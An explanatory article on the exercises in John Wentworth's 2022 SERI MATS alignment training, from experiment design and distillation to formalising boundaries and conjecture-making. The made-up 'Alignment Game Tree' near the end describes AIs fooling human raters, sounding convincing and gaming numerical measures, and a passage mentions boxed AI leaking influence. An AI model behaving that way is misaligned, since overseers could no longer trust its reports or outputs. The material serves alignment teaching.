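# A participant's takeaways from John Wentworth's SERI MATS training stream, 2022

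## What was Wentworth's 2022 training stream, and which research skills was it meant to teach?

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers and users intend. In 2022 the field had no agreed method and several competing research agendas. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, was pursuing one of them. The AXRP podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) is about his plan to understand agency through "natural abstractions".

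His standard example is a gas in a box, which he uses again in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time an observer can predict the gas only from its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. An alien or a machine would have to use the same three quantities. Wentworth wants a mathematical theory of such summaries, partly so that researchers can recognize the concepts inside a neural network. That aim helps explain much of his training, in which participants repeatedly turn loose ideas into exact ones.

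Wentworth spent a good part of 2022 training people, mostly in MATS. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he lists this as one reason he had less time for research than he expected.

### MATS and its two cohorts of 2022

MATS, then short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) first ran it, so it was called SERI MATS. The program has grown considerably since then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors announced for summer 2026.

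In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the announcement for that year's summer cohort, the SERI MATS organizers said they thought working one-to-one with a mentor taught research better and faster than a reading list. They also thought many capable people stayed out of the field for mundane reasons, such as a lack of contacts, peers to talk to or stable income. Mentors' time was the scarce resource, so each mentor set selection questions and the program deferred to mentors on how to run things. That deference helps explain why Wentworth's stream, the group of participants working under him, had a curriculum so much his own.

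Wentworth taught in two cohorts in 2022, one in summer and one in winter. The summer scholars had four weeks of online reading and discussion, a two-week "research sprint" to test their fit with a mentor, and eight weeks in Berkeley, California, ending in mid-September. Wentworth's essay about his teaching methods describes this group. The winter cohort followed on a different timetable.

SERI MATS's *Winter 2022 Cohort* announcement (2022) listed 17 mentors, among them Wentworth, Neel Nanda, Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy. Scholars would train online for six weeks, from 7 November to 14 or 16 December (the announcement gives both dates), at 10 to 20 hours a week, with a $6,000 stipend for those who completed the training. Selected scholars would then work full-time in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February for a further $16,000, meeting their mentor for an hour or two a week. The organizers'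 ideal applicant knew the field about as well as someone who had finished the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals, and had done technical research before, preferably at postgraduate level.

A participant in Wentworth's winter stream, writing as RohanS, described the online training in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022) so that other people could try the exercises themselves. The account appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose *MATS Program* page dates it to 24 December 2022, little more than a week after the training ended.

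Participants met four days a week in Gathertown, an online meeting space, for workshops that usually lasted about an hour and sometimes nearly two. Over six weeks, that made 24 workshops and between 24 and 48 hours together. The advertised workload was between 60 and 120 hours, which left time for preparation and homework. The first week was for introductions but included some demanding exercises. The next three covered experiments, writing and theory. The fifth covered strategy for the field as a whole, and in the sixth, participants made research plans and brought them to Wentworth for criticism.

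### Where a researcher's information comes from

Wentworth explained the thinking behind his exercises in *MATS Models*, which he published on 9 July 2022, during the summer cohort. He treats research as a search through an exponentially large space of possible theories, only a tiny fraction of which are true or useful. Anyone who finds a good theory must therefore have obtained enough information to rule out the rest, and he asks where that information comes from.

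Information is measured in bits. A yes/no question with two equally likely answers yields one bit, and the answer halves the number of candidates. Wentworth gives no figures, but if exactly one of 1,024 equally likely theories is true, for example, finding it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Ten questions are enough if each splits the remaining theories evenly, leaving 512 after the first, 256 after the second, and one after the tenth.

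The speed of the search depends on that even split. A researcher who doesn't know how to group the theories has to test them one by one. The answer is nearly always no, so the first test yields only about 0.01 bits on average, and the search takes roughly 512 tests. The gap widens quickly as theories become more complicated. If candidates can differ in 20 independent yes/no features instead of 10, there are more than a million of them. Questions that split the candidates evenly still find the right one in 20 steps, while testing one by one takes about half a million.

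Wentworth argues that researchers need theory because "blind empiricism" would take exponentially many experiments in a world with very many variables. With a theory, he says, a researcher can identify the question that will eliminate a large part of the space of possibilities at once. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he still maintains that brute-force trial and error mostly works in fields where theory has already narrowed the search.

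Theory only chooses the question, however, and the physical world has to supply the answer. Here Wentworth objects to the way most people learn to design experiments. The usual textbook experiment asks whether one treatment beats another, and so returns one bit at most. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), an essay he posted in September and assigned to the winter trainees, he argues that the real yield is usually close to zero. He had once worked as a data scientist at a startup that tested changes to its sign-up pages. The team believed it was learning which content and which buttons users preferred. Wentworth later found that slow servers were driving users away, and that some of the largest "effects" came from changes that happened to hide the delay. (He admits in a footnote that he made up the percentages in the story, though not the pattern.)

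Picking an experiment so well understood that nothing can confound it doesn't help either, because the researcher can already guess the result. Someone who is 99% sure the answer is "yes" gains only about 0.08 bits of information on average by checking.

Wentworth's remedy is to measure many things at once, as microscopes and server logs do, to get what he calls a "firehose of bits". In machine learning, he suggests looking at a matrix's largest singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. They can reveal whether information is passing through a single narrow channel. They can also reveal something nobody had thought to ask about, which Wentworth considers the larger benefit.

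In the essay's comments, one reader objected that the more variables a researcher measures, the more of them will correlate by chance. With 20 independent measurements and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Wentworth would presumably answer that he wants rich data to build a model of what is going on, not to collect significant results. He does point out that three or more variables can sometimes reveal what causes what when two cannot. But a pattern found by looking at everything still needs a fresh test, and the essay barely covers that step.

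*MATS Models* borrows its account of how theory and experiment fit together from the writer Jason Crawford's history of the transistor. Researchers noticed odd behavior in semiconductors, devised a theory to explain it, and built a device based on that theory. The device then behaved in a new, unexpected way, which sent them back to theorizing. Wentworth wants alignment research to repeat this cycle quickly, so he prefers fast experiments to slow ones.

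The argument explains convincingly why a researcher needs both halves, but it helps less with the hard part, which is finding a question that splits the possible theories evenly. Real theories are not a numbered list of equally likely options, and the true one may not be on anybody's list. Finding such a question takes skill, and Wentworth has a separate hypothesis about what that skill consists of.

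### Tracking extra information

In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* (2022), Wentworth observes that much expertise is hard to pass on by explanation, and that experts may not even notice they have it. He hypothesizes that a great deal of this hidden skill consists of keeping a running estimate, while performing a task, of something that is not directly visible. A poker player estimates what the opponents are holding, a programmer estimates roughly how long each part of the code will take to run, and a writer estimates where a reader will become confused.

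Wentworth's main example is a story the physicist Richard Feynman told about himself. When mathematicians described a theorem to him, Feynman imagined an object that satisfied each condition as they stated it, such as a pair of balls that gained colors and then hair. When they reached the conclusion, he checked it against the object and told them the theorem was false if it did not fit. To an onlooker, he seemed to have uncanny mathematical judgment. Wentworth suggests that a student who asked Feynman how he did it might have learned nothing, since Feynman may have assumed that everybody did the same. The student should instead have asked the question in the essay's title.

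If the hypothesis is right, a teacher can turn hidden skills into exercises by making people do the tracking deliberately and out loud. The winter program did a lot of this. Of the dozen kinds of tracking in the essay, at least four had a workshop that practiced them directly:

- keeping a prototypical example in mind, meaning a concrete and typical case of whatever an abstract statement is about;
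- following the picture in a reader's head;
- checking what type of mathematical object each term refers to;
- noticing which constraints are "taut", Wentworth's word for the problems that defeat one proposal after another.

A fifth, estimating how long a program will run, was an optional extra.

Wentworth says he is exploring this hypothesis, not proving it. The Feynman story shows that one exceptional physicist used the technique, but not that it made him exceptional or that a beginner who copies it will start catching errors too. Wentworth expects the benefit to vary, because tracking something extra takes mental capacity that a person who can barely follow the main task can't spare. A trainee who is struggling with unfamiliar mathematics is therefore badly placed to practice a second skill at the same time.

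### The three-person team

For the summer cohort, Wentworth applied his ideas by putting his scholars into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". He got the last term from Eli Tyre. It combines "distiller", someone who writes clear explanations of existing technical ideas, and "facilitator", someone who helps other people get their ideas across.

Wentworth divided the work this way partly because of the argument about bits, which implies that research needs both theory and experiment. Few people are good at both, so he grouped specialists together. He chose groups of three because of a rule of thumb that when more than three people work on the same thing at the same time, somebody is usually just watching. He wanted everyone to do some of everything, but the theorist had to make sure the mathematics got done when nobody else was doing it. He found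 experimentalists the easiest to recruit, since machine learning experience shows on a résumé. Talent for theory was the hardest to recognize, especially because would-be theorists tend to explain themselves badly.

The facilitator's job is to deal with that last problem. Wentworth credits Nate Soares, another winter mentor, with the claim that turning a vague intuition into rigorous mathematics is work for at most two people, and that the second should only facilitate. At minimum, the facilitator is what programmers call a rubber duck, a silent listener to whom they explain a problem until they understand it. A good facilitator also asks for examples, summarizes what they have understood so far and restates the central claim, so that the theorist can see where the two of them understand the idea differently.

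Facilitators do not suggest solutions, point out flaws or contribute ideas, because Wentworth thinks a helpful suggestion can easily replace a fragile, half-formed intuition with the helper's own idea. Within those limits, he wants facilitators to be annoying, and he reports that practically nobody is annoying enough about demanding concrete examples. He thinks distilling draws on the same ability as facilitating, because a writer also has to keep two mental pictures matched, their own and the reader's.

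RohanS mentions no such fixed teams in the winter training. People worked in groups of two or three and did not form project groups until the final week. The facilitator role remained, but partners took turns at it and it was called the "duck".

Participants told Wentworth that doing each workshop even once was valuable, but he writes in *MATS Models* that he had "no idea" how often people should repeat them, or whether they teach the skills in a lasting way at all. Many of the skills seemed uncontroversial to RohanS, who guessed that Wentworth stresses some of them more than other alignment researchers would. That seems likely, because almost any technical researcher would benefit from thinking in concrete examples, whereas the ability to find an exact definition for an intuitive concept is most useful to someone who shares Wentworth's view of what alignment research needs.

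## What did the exercises on experiments, reading and writing involve, and which helped?

Wentworth's trainees did their first experiment on the fourth day of the program, using a toy car track instead of a computer. In the second week, they experimented with neural networks. Afterwards, RohanS preferred theory and writing to experiments.

### The ball and the cup

Wentworth put a curved Hot Wheels track on a table, so that a metal ball released at the top would roll down, fly off the end and land somewhere along a line on the floor. Groups of two or three had to tell him how far from the end of the track to place a cup to catch the ball. They could ask him for measurements, and the goal was to succeed in as few tries as possible, ideally one. Participants were practicing how to find out where a model of a physical system is wrong before relying on it.

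School physics may not be enough, as an example with invented dimensions shows. Suppose the ball drops 0.3 m on the track, leaves it horizontally and then falls 0.8 m to the floor. Without friction, the ball would slide and all the energy from the drop would go into forward motion, so mgh = ½mv² and the speed would be about 2.43 m/s. The fall takes about 0.40 seconds, so the ball would land about 0.98 m from the end of the track.

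But a real ball rolls, and some of the energy goes into spinning it. For a solid ball that doesn't slip, the equation becomes mgh = ½mv² + ⅕mv². The speed drops to about 2.05 m/s and the distance to about 0.83 m. The two predictions differ by 15 cm, which is more than the width of most cups.

Even the better prediction can miss the cup. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, describes the workshop through two characters drawn from several real sessions. One of them, Alison, remembers to include the spin in her energy calculation. She sees the track flex when Wentworth pokes it but decides that this can't matter much, and her ball misses the cup entirely.

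Robert checks each part of the problem against reality. He films a falling ball and compares it with the textbook prediction frame by frame, which confirms that nothing odd happens in the air. Then he films the ball rolling to the bottom of the track, notices the bending, and realizes that he doesn't need to understand it. All he needs from the track is the ball's final speed, which he can get from how far the ball moves between frames.

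With the invented dimensions, a track that absorbed a tenth of the energy by bending would make the ball land about 4 cm short. A reader of the essay suggested that the ball might slide down the steep first stretch instead of rolling. Less energy would then go into spin, and the ball would land farther out. These errors have opposite effects, and the standard equations can't be used to tell which is larger. Measuring the ball's speed accounts for both.

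In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's essay, Wentworth estimated a success rate of roughly 5 to 15%, with half of the successes due to luck. One person dropped a factor of two from the simplest calculation and happened to get the right answer for that day's track. About half of those who estimated the speed from video succeeded, but he recalled only four such cases. One group that failed had averaged its video estimate with its calculated speed as a compromise between two members. Wentworth's figures cover all his sessions, so they don't show how RohanS's cohort did.

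The success rate may have been low partly because some people misunderstood the rules. The rules allowed partial runs but discouraged anything close to a full one, and several readers assumed that rolling the ball all the way down the track would be cheating, or at least bad form. Wentworth replied that the rules explicitly permitted it, and he clarified the wording. When a later reviewer asked whether the problem was solvable without that roll, he said it seemed "way harder".

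Wentworth discouraged near-complete runs because he meant the exercise as a metaphor for AI. Nobody knows when an advanced system might suddenly become far more capable, so its builders should stop their tests well short of that point. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, objected that filming the ball to the end of the track is like letting an AI grow explosively and cutting the power just before it starts killing everyone. That is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but the exercise still teaches a good habit for any experimental field, which is to measure the quantity that matters instead of deriving it from untested assumptions.

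RohanS found the exercise fun and said it led to "a couple interesting takeaways", which he put in a separate document to avoid spoiling it for others.

### Looking inside a digit classifier

Before the first meeting of the second week, participants discussed posts by Vivek Hebbar on "basin broadness" and trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. After a day for questions, they had to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian of the network's loss, or the singular values of its behavioral gradients.

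The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each parameter. A trained network sits near the bottom of a basin. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, describes how the landscape curves there.

Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in the loss landscape, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. A step of length ε from the bottom of a basin raises the loss by about ½λε², so the loss rises steeply in directions where λ is large. If λ is zero, the direction is flat, and the parameters can change slightly along it with almost no effect on the loss. A broad basin has many flat or nearly flat directions.

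Two parameters are enough to show this. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its squared-error loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero at a = b = 1. All the second derivatives at that point equal 2, so the Hessian is a 2×2 matrix of 2s, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.

The eigenvalue 4 belongs to the direction in which a and b grow together, and raising both to 1.1 gives a loss of about 0.044. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the direction in which one grows while the other shrinks, and setting a = 1.1 and b = 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.0001. This direction is flat because the network's output depends on its two parameters only through their product ab, so a = 2 and b = ½ would work just as well.

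A behavioral gradient shows how the network's output on one input would change if each parameter changed slightly. In the example the output is ab, so the behavioral gradient at a = b = 1 is (1, 1). The exercise stacks the gradients for all the inputs into one matrix, whose singular values measure how strongly the outputs respond to parameter changes in particular directions. Here the only nonzero singular value is √2, which corresponds to increasing a and b equally. When a squared-error loss is exactly zero, the Hessian's eigenvalues are twice the squares of the singular values (here 2 × 2 = 4), so both calculations give the same flat directions.

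On the fourth day, participants had to run many experiments and plot many graphs to work out what they had measured two days earlier. MNIST can mislead them in at least one way. Some pixels near the edges are blank in every training image, and if the program represents blank pixels as zeros, the weights attached to them never affect the output. Each of these weights adds a flat direction, so the number of flat directions partly reflects blank pixels, not just how economically the network represents digits.

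RohanS got little done on either day, and he wrote that some others struggled too. He concluded that good alignment research might require this kind of skill and that he should seriously consider improving it. The exercise was therefore useful for revealing a weakness, but it did little to fix it. The workshops also depended on each other, since participants who hadn't finished the calculation had little to interpret.

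The Hessian's size adds to the difficulty. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs is small by modern standards, but it has 79,510 parameters. Its Hessian has about 6.3 billion entries and takes up about 25 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The behavioral gradients for 100 images form a matrix of 1,000 by 79,510, which takes up about a third of a gigabyte. A beginner who starts with the full Hessian can get stuck before studying what the network has learned.

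Wentworth's optional bonus exercise for the week addressed this sort of problem. He asked participants to predict the shape of every variable in their own code, such as a single number, a vector of length 40,000 or a 100-by-1,000 matrix, and then run the code to check. Next, he asked them to estimate how long each part would take to within a factor of ten, assuming that a processor performs 1 to 10 billion operations per second.

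For the network above, finding all the Hessian's eigenvalues by standard methods takes on the order of 79,510³ operations, or 5 × 10¹⁴. At Wentworth's assumed speeds, that would take 14 hours to 6 days. Finding the singular values of the smaller matrix takes roughly 1,000² × 79,510 operations, or 8 to 80 seconds, so someone who made this estimate first would know which calculation to choose.

Wentworth wrote that he usually tracks shapes and runtimes in his head while writing numerical code, and he recommended the exercise to people who had trouble following the day's programming. Its advantage is that the computer corrects each guess immediately. The summer cohort had estimated runtimes for similar programs, but the exercise didn't fit the winter schedule. That was unfortunate, because the people who most needed it probably had the least time for optional work.

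In a comment on *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, Wentworth also pointed readers to his lectures on applied linear algebra. He said the second and third were especially relevant to the parts of experiment week that people had found hard. He drew on the cohort's confusions when making the lectures, but didn't record them in time for the cohort to use. The lectures would be a good place to start for someone trying the week alone.

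### Predicting how an experiment will mislead

Between doing the calculation and interpreting it, participants spent a day on Wentworth's claim that experiments rarely measure what their designers intend. They read the abstracts of experimental papers, for instance in machine learning, and explained how each experiment might be measuring something else. The aim was to practice predicting misleading or unexpected results, not to find fault with published work. RohanS did not evaluate this workshop.

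In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, Wentworth demonstrates the method on a study of young poison frogs. According to the study's abstract, individual frogs did not behave consistently in activity tests but families did, possibly in part because of genes. Before reading further, Wentworth guessed that the researchers had not isolated genetic effects, because siblings might have grown up near each other.

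The paper supported his suspicion. It covered only 17 frogs. It also described how fathers carry their tadpoles to pools of water in plants at different heights, so families could have had different early environments. The researchers had controlled the test conditions but made little effort to control what happened to the frogs beforehand. Wentworth is right that the data couldn't separate the effects of genes from those of a common environment, though he is a little unfair to the abstract, which mentions both.

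Wentworth illustrates his remedy of measuring many different things with Feynman's story about rats in a long corridor of doors. The experimenter wanted the rats to learn to go to the third door from wherever they started, but they kept returning to the door where they had last found food. He made the doors look alike, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the lights in the laboratory. They still returned to the old door until he laid the corridor in sand, because they had been recognizing their position by the sound of the floor.

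The story is a better example of persistence than of Wentworth's preference for rich data. The experimenter ruled out one explanation at a time, in effect using a series of yes/no tests, and found the answer because he kept suspecting that something else was going on. Readers can practice that suspicion on abstracts in an hour with no equipment, so this is the easiest exercise of the week to repeat.

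*MATS Models* describes a companion exercise from the summer on designing new experiments. It doesn't appear among RohanS's winter workshops. Small groups took a concept or argument and looked for quick ways to probe it. Wentworth wanted them to find a way of looking at the system that would show whether a hypothesis was true, false or "just totally confused". The classifier exercise involving singular values is an experiment of this kind.

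Groups apparently found the distinction hard to apply by themselves. Wentworth admitted that the exercise still needed work and relied heavily on his feedback about whether an idea was a way to look at the system or only a way to answer a question. That makes it a poor choice for people training without a mentor, who can see that an experiment ran quickly but may not notice that it could only have answered one question.

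### Reading with an example in mind

Writing week began with a reading exercise in which participants took a technical text, paused after each sentence to pick out the key terms, and thought of a prototypical example for each. They started with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous function from a closed disk (one that includes its edge) to itself leaves at least one point where it was. They had to think of typical functions of this kind and find the fixed point of each.

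If the function rotates the disk by 90 degrees, the fixed point is the center. If it sends every point to a single point p, then p is fixed. A reflection across a diameter fixes every point on that diameter, so the theorem can't guarantee exactly one fixed point.

Examples also show why the theorem has its conditions. Rotating a ring moves every point, because the center, which would stay still, is in the hole. A disk without its edge also fails if each point moves halfway toward one spot on the missing edge, since only that spot could stay still and it isn't part of the disk. A reader who has tried these cases understands why the theorem requires a closed disk, and is unlikely to apply it to the wrong shape.

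The group then repeated the exercise with more general versions of the theorem and with abstracts of machine learning papers. In the summer version, Wentworth had told people to choose papers from unfamiliar fields and guess what they meant without looking everything up, while a partner complained whenever an example was too vague. A reader who guesses can invent a vivid example of the wrong thing. Wentworth suggested that groups compare notes partway through, but his reason was that one group might have found a better way to interpret the instructions.

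RohanS concluded that an example can make complicated material easier to follow, and that writers should try to give a good one. Wentworth teaches a stricter version, "concrete before abstract", which puts an example before every abstract idea, even within a sentence. He calls it probably the most valuable writing tool he uses, but admits he is often too lazy to apply it.

### Writing to understand

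For the rest of the week, participants wrote a distillation, a clear explanation of an existing idea. Wentworth told them to choose a mathematical concept they didn't yet understand as a whole, even though they knew the individual words. They had to write a first draft by Wednesday and post the finished piece online before the following week.

RohanS thought this was a very good prompt. He had never deliberately looked for mathematical topics slightly beyond him that he would like to learn and write about, and he quickly thought of several exciting ones. He chose transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, but spent most of his time learning about them and never finished the piece. He still listed the exercise among those most worth revisiting and hoped to do it several more times on his own.

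So his praise is for the prompt and for what it made him want to learn. He hadn't written a full distillation, so he can't say much about whether writing one improves understanding. The short timetable was probably part of the reason he hadn't. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes a six-week course, developed with some advice from Wentworth, that set aside three weeks for writing a distillation. Participants would spend the first week mainly on understanding the material, have a basic version by the end of the second, and complete the full post by the end of the third.

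On Wednesday, participants exchanged drafts. Each reader told the writer what picture or prototypical example came to mind while reading, and the writer compared it with the intended one. Writers who have just learned a subject easily overlook missing steps, and a polite reader may say yes when asked "Is this clear?" It is much harder to describe the right picture without understanding the text. RohanS called this a good exercise and found it useful for spotting things he hadn't explained properly.

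He missed the last workshop of the week, on opening sentences, because it fell on Thanksgiving. In the summer version, participants drafted several openings, swapped them with a partner, and then revised. Each opening was meant to give a concrete picture of the subject and a reason to care about it.

The optional exercise for writing week was to study the style of a famous scientific paper. Participants could choose Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory, Alan Turing's on how patterns form in living things, or one of Albert Einstein's from 1905. Wentworth suspected that all three men were unusually good communicators, because these papers reached many readers despite their difficult subjects. He asked participants to look for techniques they could use themselves.

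One commenter on RohanS's account had tried this exercise in the Distillation for Alignment Practicum and hadn't found it very useful. The Einstein paper seemed reasonably well written, but it yielded little beyond obvious advice, such as keeping to one idea per paragraph and defining the symbols in equations. The commenter wondered whether other papers would teach more, or whether textbooks, videos and casual writing are better at communicating ideas. Another possible reason is that these papers owe much of their influence to what they discovered, so a student who picks them for their success can't easily tell which features of the prose contributed to it. A partner's description of a draft, by contrast, directly shows which passages need work.

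## What did the exercises on formal theory and on choosing problems involve, and which helped?

In the fourth week, participants moved from explaining other people's mathematics to trying to develop their own. RohanS lists two of that week's four workshops among the exercises most worth revisiting, although only one of them went well for him.

### Defining a boundary

Before the first meeting, participants read *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. Each separates a living system from its surroundings, and Critch thinks the separation is more than the system's own subjective judgment.

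He wants the concept for bargaining theory. The standard formulas for choosing a deal need a "disagreement point", which is what each side gets if the talks fail. John Nash's formula, for example, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over that point. Suppose two people are dividing $100, care only about money and will get nothing if they disagree. If x is the first person's share, the formula maximizes x(100 − x) and gives each person $50. If the first person would get $40 without a deal, it maximizes (x − 40)(100 − x) instead, and the first person gets $70. Critch points out that such a fallback stays fixed only if something protects it from what happens during the talks, as a home does for someone who can leave.

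Groups of two or three participants had about ten minutes to define a boundary mathematically. The definition had to be precise, assume as little as possible and serve Critch's purposes. After comparing results, everyone worked on one group's definition, either sharpening it or looking for mistakes. The definition relied on a notion of power or control, so they tried to define that too.

Critch had published his own answer on 30 October, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), and it gives an idea of what the exercise demands. He divides the world into the organism's inside (V), its environment (E) and a boundary with two parts. The passive part (P) carries influence inward, and the active part (A) carries it outward. At each time step t, the inward leak is

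I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

The inward leak is the number of bits that the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the organism's next inside state and actions when you already know its present inside state and boundary. If a coin lands outside and the inside copies the result without anything passing through P, the leak is one bit. A matching formula measures outward leaks, and the boundary is perfect when both leaks are zero.

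Wentworth then asked how participants' definitions related to "boxed" AI, a system that affects the world only through designated channels and does not try to acquire others. In Critch's terms, a boxed AI that influences the world by some other route has an outward leak. Measuring the leak would help an engineer, but preventing it is a separate problem. RohanS found the boxing question interesting as well.

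The last question was what would go wrong if someone relied heavily on the definition. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth illustrates why this matters with a device that gives off stray radio signals. Engineers might ensure that these signals have zero correlation with the secret signals inside, but a clever adversary could still extract information with more sophisticated statistics.

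For example, suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the stray signal is its square. The correlation between them is zero, but anyone who observes a 0 knows the secret is 0, and on average the signal reveals about 0.92 bits. If the engineers require zero mutual information instead, no such leak is possible, however hard the adversary tries. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a True Name.

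Nobody in the workshop thought they had found the True Name of boundaries. One difficulty is movement. A person who turns left or right depending on a traffic light ends up in different places, so if a model's variables describe what is at each place and time, no fixed set of them contains exactly that person in both cases. A variable such as "the temperature of this person's skin, wherever it is" avoids the problem, but it assumes that somebody has already located the skin.

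RohanS called the exercise very useful and fun. He had never thought of trying it, and found it quite easy to come up with interesting ideas.

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth makes finding the right definition the central task of most projects. One commenter doubted that a right definition always exists, and warned that researchers get attached to a neat formalization and stop seeing what it leaves out. Wentworth replied that when there is no right definition, the concept was usually confused to begin with. That may be so, but someone ten minutes into the exercise can't tell whether a concept is confused or just difficult.

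### Checking a definition

On the third day of theory week, participants began testing their definitions by looking for degrees of freedom, the things that can change without affecting whether the definition applies. They then asked whether the intuitive concept also still applied after the same changes.

A definition can have too little freedom or too much. For example, defining the boundary of a body as a particular collection of skin cells allows too little, because the boundary would cease to exist as the cells are replaced. Defining it as any closed surface with the body inside allows too much, because a surface one meter away from the skin would also qualify.

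The other check was the type signature, a programmer's term for the kind of thing something is and the inputs and outputs it can have. Defining a boundary as a region of space might work for a fence, but not for a firewall, which separates computers that may be in different buildings. Critch uses functions that take the state of the whole world and return the state of the boundary, which can describe both. RohanS didn't say how useful these checks were, but they are easy to apply alone because they need only a definition and a few examples.

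Participants had practiced finding examples the day before. They worked in pairs, spending ten minutes on each concept from a list. One person looked for cases they had never thought of as examples, and the other acted as the facilitator, or "duck". RohanS thought the exercise was pretty good, though some concepts suited it much better than others.

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth uses the concept of a stable equilibrium, a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. A less obvious example might be supermarket checkout lines, which even out because shoppers join the shortest one. Participants in the summer version also used each concept to look for something interesting about the new example. With the checkouts, that might be how quickly the lines even out again after a register closes.

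Wentworth gives two reasons for the exercise. People who know a mathematical tool often fail to notice where it applies, and searching for unfamiliar cases trains them to notice. Unfamiliar cases also force them to decide which parts of a concept are essential. The exercise gets harder as people learn more, because they have already used the easy examples.

### From a story to a conjecture

The week ended with the conjecture workshop, where participants had to make a claim using high-level concepts, such as boundaries, and then prove it from mathematical definitions of those concepts. Wentworth's summer instructions in *MATS Models* break down the work of making the claim, with one person developing the idea and a facilitator helping them articulate it.

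The person begins with a concrete story. Wentworth's is about planning a party for ten people. If each guest could do 20 different things that night, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, combinations, and the host wants one of them.

The next step is to make a concrete claim about the story, which here is that the host has to send all ten people the same time and place, because the plan fails if half of them receive different invitations. During these two steps, the facilitator keeps asking what each vague phrase corresponds to physically.

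The person then says, more generally, that a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction" to steer part of the world into a small set of possible states. The facilitator has them repeat this slowly, gives each important thing in it a name and asks what type of thing each one is.

The fourth step is to state the claim mathematically. In Wentworth's rough version, many of the host's actions must score near the top of the available range on the expected value of log Q(X), where X is the state the world ends up in and Q is a probability distribution over states in which the party succeeds. An action scores well if it tends to lead to states that are typical of a successful party.

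Taken literally, this version doesn't work. If Q gives failed parties zero probability, any action that leaves any chance of failure has an expected score of minus infinity, so all realistic actions get the same score. Giving failed parties a small positive probability would fix this. A facilitator who kept asking for examples might well reveal the problem.

Finally, the person "wiggles" the example, as a geometry student might move the corners of a triangle to see what stays true. The host can move the party from Friday to Saturday if all ten invitations change together, but changing only one spoils the plan. The formal claim should allow the first kind of change and rule out the second. Wentworth describes the steps as very loose and probably far from the best possible.

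RohanS found the idea of the workshop really exciting but couldn't quickly think of a suitable conjecture. He went ahead with a statement that didn't make much sense, and concluded that finding a good one was an interesting challenge in itself. He says the winter instructions began with a high-level claim. Starting from a story, like the one about the party, might have been easier for him.

Wentworth replied that he had allowed too little time for many of the workshops, but that this was the only one he had otherwise run badly. He had previously run it for people who were selected differently and needed different help. This time, many participants turned an intuitive concept into a definition and stopped there, so they had no claim to prove. He wished he had stressed that a conjecture usually needs two sets of properties, one to assume and one to derive from it.

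*«Boundaries», Part 3a* contains a small example of what was missing. Critch assumes that a rule which looks only at an organism's inside and boundary perfectly predicts its next inside state and actions, and derives that the inward leak is zero. The proof is short, since the environment can't improve a prediction that is already perfect, but he needed this assumption as well as his definition of a leak to have anything to prove.

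### Finding the hard parts

Wentworth also wanted participants to choose better problems, and they started practicing this on the first day. In pairs, they found something about alignment they disagreed about, discussed it for about ten minutes, then changed partners and found a new disagreement. RohanS noticed that he mostly didn't have views of his own to argue from. He thought he might develop some by studying what experienced researchers disagree about.

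In the third day's exercise, participants imagined having a USB stick containing a "hypercomputer", which finishes any program within microseconds, however many steps it takes. They chose a task and wrote a program for it, such as working out what a user meant by instructions in English and doing it, or finding the structures inside a neural network that represent human concepts. The program had to work reliably even in situations very unlike its training data.

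A perfect chess program is easy to write for a machine with unlimited computing power, because it can try every possible game and the rules define a win. A program for following the English instructions could also try every possible response, but the programmer would still need a test for whether a response was what the user meant. Wentworth let participants leave such parts as comments marked "to do", provided they thought about the inputs and outputs. The purpose of the exercise was to find these parts.

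RohanS thought the exercise was only OK for him at that stage. He had little sense of what a hypercomputer could help with and no concrete idea of how to start any of the programs, so he never reached the obstacles he was supposed to find. Writing the chess program first might help someone in his position, because it shows what a complete solution looks like when the goal is well defined.

The Alignment Game Tree takes a more direct route to the obstacles. In groups of two or three, one person listed as many alignment proposals as possible in a shared document, and the others wrote underneath how each would fail. The first person could add a patch, which the others could then try to break, but groups were supposed to cover many proposals instead of pursuing one in depth. Here is a short tree, made up as an illustration:

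- Proposal: People rate an AI's actions, and training favors the highly rated ones.
  - Break: Raters make mistakes, so the AI learns to do whatever looks good to them.
    - Patch: A second AI points out flaws that the raters missed.
      - Break: The raters have to judge the second AI too, and it can learn to sound convincing.
- Proposal: Designers replace the raters with a numerical measure of success.
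  - Break: The AI finds ways to raise the number without doing what the designers wanted.
    - Patch: The designers add a new measure for each trick they discover.
      - Break: A more capable AI finds tricks that they haven't discovered.

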